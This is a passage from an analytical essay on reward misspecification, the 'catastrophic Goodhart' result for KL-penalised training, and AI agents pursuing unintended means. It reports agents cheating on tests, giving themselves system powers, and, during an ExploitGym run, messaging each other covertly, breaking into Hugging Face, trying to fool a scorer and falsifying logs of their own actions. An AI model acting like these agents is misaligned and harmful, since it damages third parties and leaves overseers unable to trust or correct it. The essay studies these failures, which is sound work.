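| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 | 9.7 | 2.4 |
| Heavy-tailed, standard deviation 1.7 | about 14 | about 0.35 | about 140 | about 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a search a thousand times larger produces a score ten times higher and a line that is hardly better than average.

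Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this. They accept any option whose score passes a threshold $t$ and ask what happens as the threshold rises. The average true value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} E[V \mid X + V \geq t] = E[V],$$

if four conditions hold. True value and error are independent. True value has a finite average. The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed, which implies that when the sum of two errors is huge, one of them is usually responsible for nearly all of it. And extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors have light enough tails instead, and there is no upper limit on true value, the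 average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.

### A penalty that does not always protect

These results matter for language models because developers often train them on a learned score. They fit a reward model to people's ratings of answers, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Since the reward model makes mistakes, they usually subtract a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The training then looks for the behaviour $\pi$ that maximises

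$$E[U(\pi)] - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's behaviour, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how different the two are, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and being no more useful. For example, it could answer exactly as before except that one answer in 100,000 had a score a million points too high. This would raise its average reward by ten points. The penalty for departing from the original model would be tiny, because with heavy-tailed errors the original would already give such answers now and then.

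This proves that such behaviour is possible, but it doesn't prove that training would produce it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the distance from the original model would both keep growing, which might still produce useful answers. They also tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

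They also say that both of their threshold results require independence, which probably fails in practice. Its failure can make things better or worse. In the breeder's trial, a tall line might do well by shading the plots next to it. If she planted a whole field with that line, the plants would shade one another and the harvest would be poor. Her score would then reward the trait that spoils the harvest, and strong selection could leave her with something worse than an average line. Selection can become useless when errors are independent, but it becomes harmful only when the score conflicts with the purpose.

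### Cheating by language models

When an AI agent writes a program, making the program pass its tests is often easier than making it work. At least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a machine-made summary of a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The figure deserves some caution because it is second-hand, and it covers only successful runs on long tasks, not everything agents do.

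In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI gives more detail about how the habit develops. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs and watching the outputs, but it found a way to get at the hidden original and copied it. Another had to publish a post with a particular timestamp through an interface that couldn't set one, so it gave itself extra powers over the computer and changed the time directly. Both agents earned a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed the agents' written reasoning and found that such behaviour became more common as training went on.

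These cases combine two of the gaps. The reward measured whether the output was right but not how the agent got it, so the objective differed from the purpose. The agents then learned to look for a way round when the intended way is blocked, which is more general than any single trick. OpenAI adds that most of the cheating consists of looking up answers on public websites or in old versions of files, and that people sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut. An engineer who asks an agent to fix a bug may be glad that it found the fix in last year's version.

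Looking for a way round often means acquiring access or tools, which are instrumental goals. Fourie describes the empirical evidence about instrumental goals as limited. One paper he cites, *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025), examines whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes language models more likely to pursue such goals. An accident in July 2026 provided a good deal more evidence.

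### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

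METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to leave one another messages through an internal software service, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into parts of its systems. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

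Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do within the rules. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An agent with such a task and plenty of computing time had nothing useful to do within the rules, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join in the longer they could keep working.

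### What the agents were trying to do

Early accounts presented this as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report says much the same. METR disagrees about the emphasis. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained it. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. (Words like "wanted" here describe the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked.)

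METR had AI systems classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' records, and 66 in gaining access or infrastructure that might be useful later. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and found the two main motives often hard to tell apart, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern. The 66 agents with a broad interest in access are the best evidence here of an instrumental goal that nobody had assigned, although that interest is less surprising during a break-in than it would be during an ordinary task such as writing a survey.

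METR understands that OpenAI had not set up the check the agents feared, a scorer that would read their records, and that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had already worked out. The agents were therefore trying to satisfy a scorer they had imagined rather than maximising their actual score. They were also not following their instructions, which told them to use only the specified weakness. "Objective" can mean either the instruction or the score, and the agents' behaviour departed from both.

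### Applying the four questions

The agents' original end came from people, because OpenAI had given each agent a task. Much of what they did afterwards fits Popa's account, since fooling the scorer was a means of passing. His account fits less well with METR's finding that some agents risked failing their own tasks so they could gather information for the others. One reasoned that its experiment would help its peers but not itself. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool and were rewarded for cooperating. If so, their behaviour resembles that of the agent that went on collecting keys. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

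The agents' aim had clearly moved away from the purpose of the test. OpenAI wanted to know whether a model could exploit a weakness by itself, so that the company could design suitable safeguards. A score that an agent gets by fooling the scorer doesn't show whether it can. The agents' reasoning shows that most had not simply misunderstood. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take particular steps on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part in the attack at all, but METR found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

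People could stop the agents but were slow to see that they needed to. Agents had been leaving one another messages through the same service since May. Staff traced a security alert on 27 June to the ExploitGym agents but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, made some repairs, and restarted its tests two days later. Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Wiener worried about this situation, in which people are able to stop a machine but don't know when they should.

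The agents also made correction harder. In about 7 per cent of the records METR examined, an agent had falsified at least one entry about its own actions. The falsified entries METR found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning was nearly always about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people, but people use the same records to investigate agents. Between three and six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did. However, some agents that METR quotes did little to resist losing their access, and only waited or posted a note to the others.

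These agents contributed little to the test OpenAI had planned. OpenAI did learn a great deal about what groups of agents can do and about the weaknesses in its own security, but only by accident, just as the passer-by on the maize farm got a meal. Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, lost control of some of its systems, and the agents downloaded four of its private code repositories.

The evidence for this is unusually good for an incident inside a company, but it has limits. METR's three investigators had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 very long records, so they relied heavily on AI systems to read them, and those systems made mistakes. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes otherwise.

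### Failures of design

One reply is that all these cases are failures of design, and that a thing can fail only if it has a purpose. The CoinRun agent counts as having done badly only because its purpose was to get coins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which assumes that the tasks had goals.

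The reply is right about that, and the history of the incident supports it. People included impossible tasks in the test, let the agents share a service, and unintentionally rewarded cheating in training. Changing the design also seems to change the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and general instructions it uses for customers. The company has an interest in that result, and the drop may not always occur, but the result would be strange if the agents had become permanently attached to an end of their own.

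However, an agent can have a purpose and still aim at something else. An accountant who steals from a charity has failed at his job, and the charity can say so because it knows what the job was for, but that does not mean he was trying to keep honest accounts. Similarly, OpenAI can judge its agents by the purpose of the ExploitGym test, but only their behaviour can show what they were aiming at. The reply therefore explains where the agents' purpose came from, but not what they aim at now.

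Calling something a failure of design also suggests that a better designer would have avoided it. Sometimes that is plausible, since moving the coin in a few levels was enough to improve the CoinRun agent greatly. It is less plausible when the fault depends on a situation nobody had thought to test. Fourie would also object to the word "failure", because he regards some unintended means as hypothetically necessary for the end people gave the system. An agent that cannot pass a required test honestly can pass it only by cheating. The fault then lies in the combination of task and reward, and engineers may not notice it until an agent has tried the task.

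The purpose is also the designer's, and other people may have no stake in it. It matters to OpenAI whether its agents misunderstood the test, learned to cheat or were obeying one another, because each problem would need a different fix. Hugging Face only needed to remove the agents from its systems, which it did a week before OpenAI told it whose they were.
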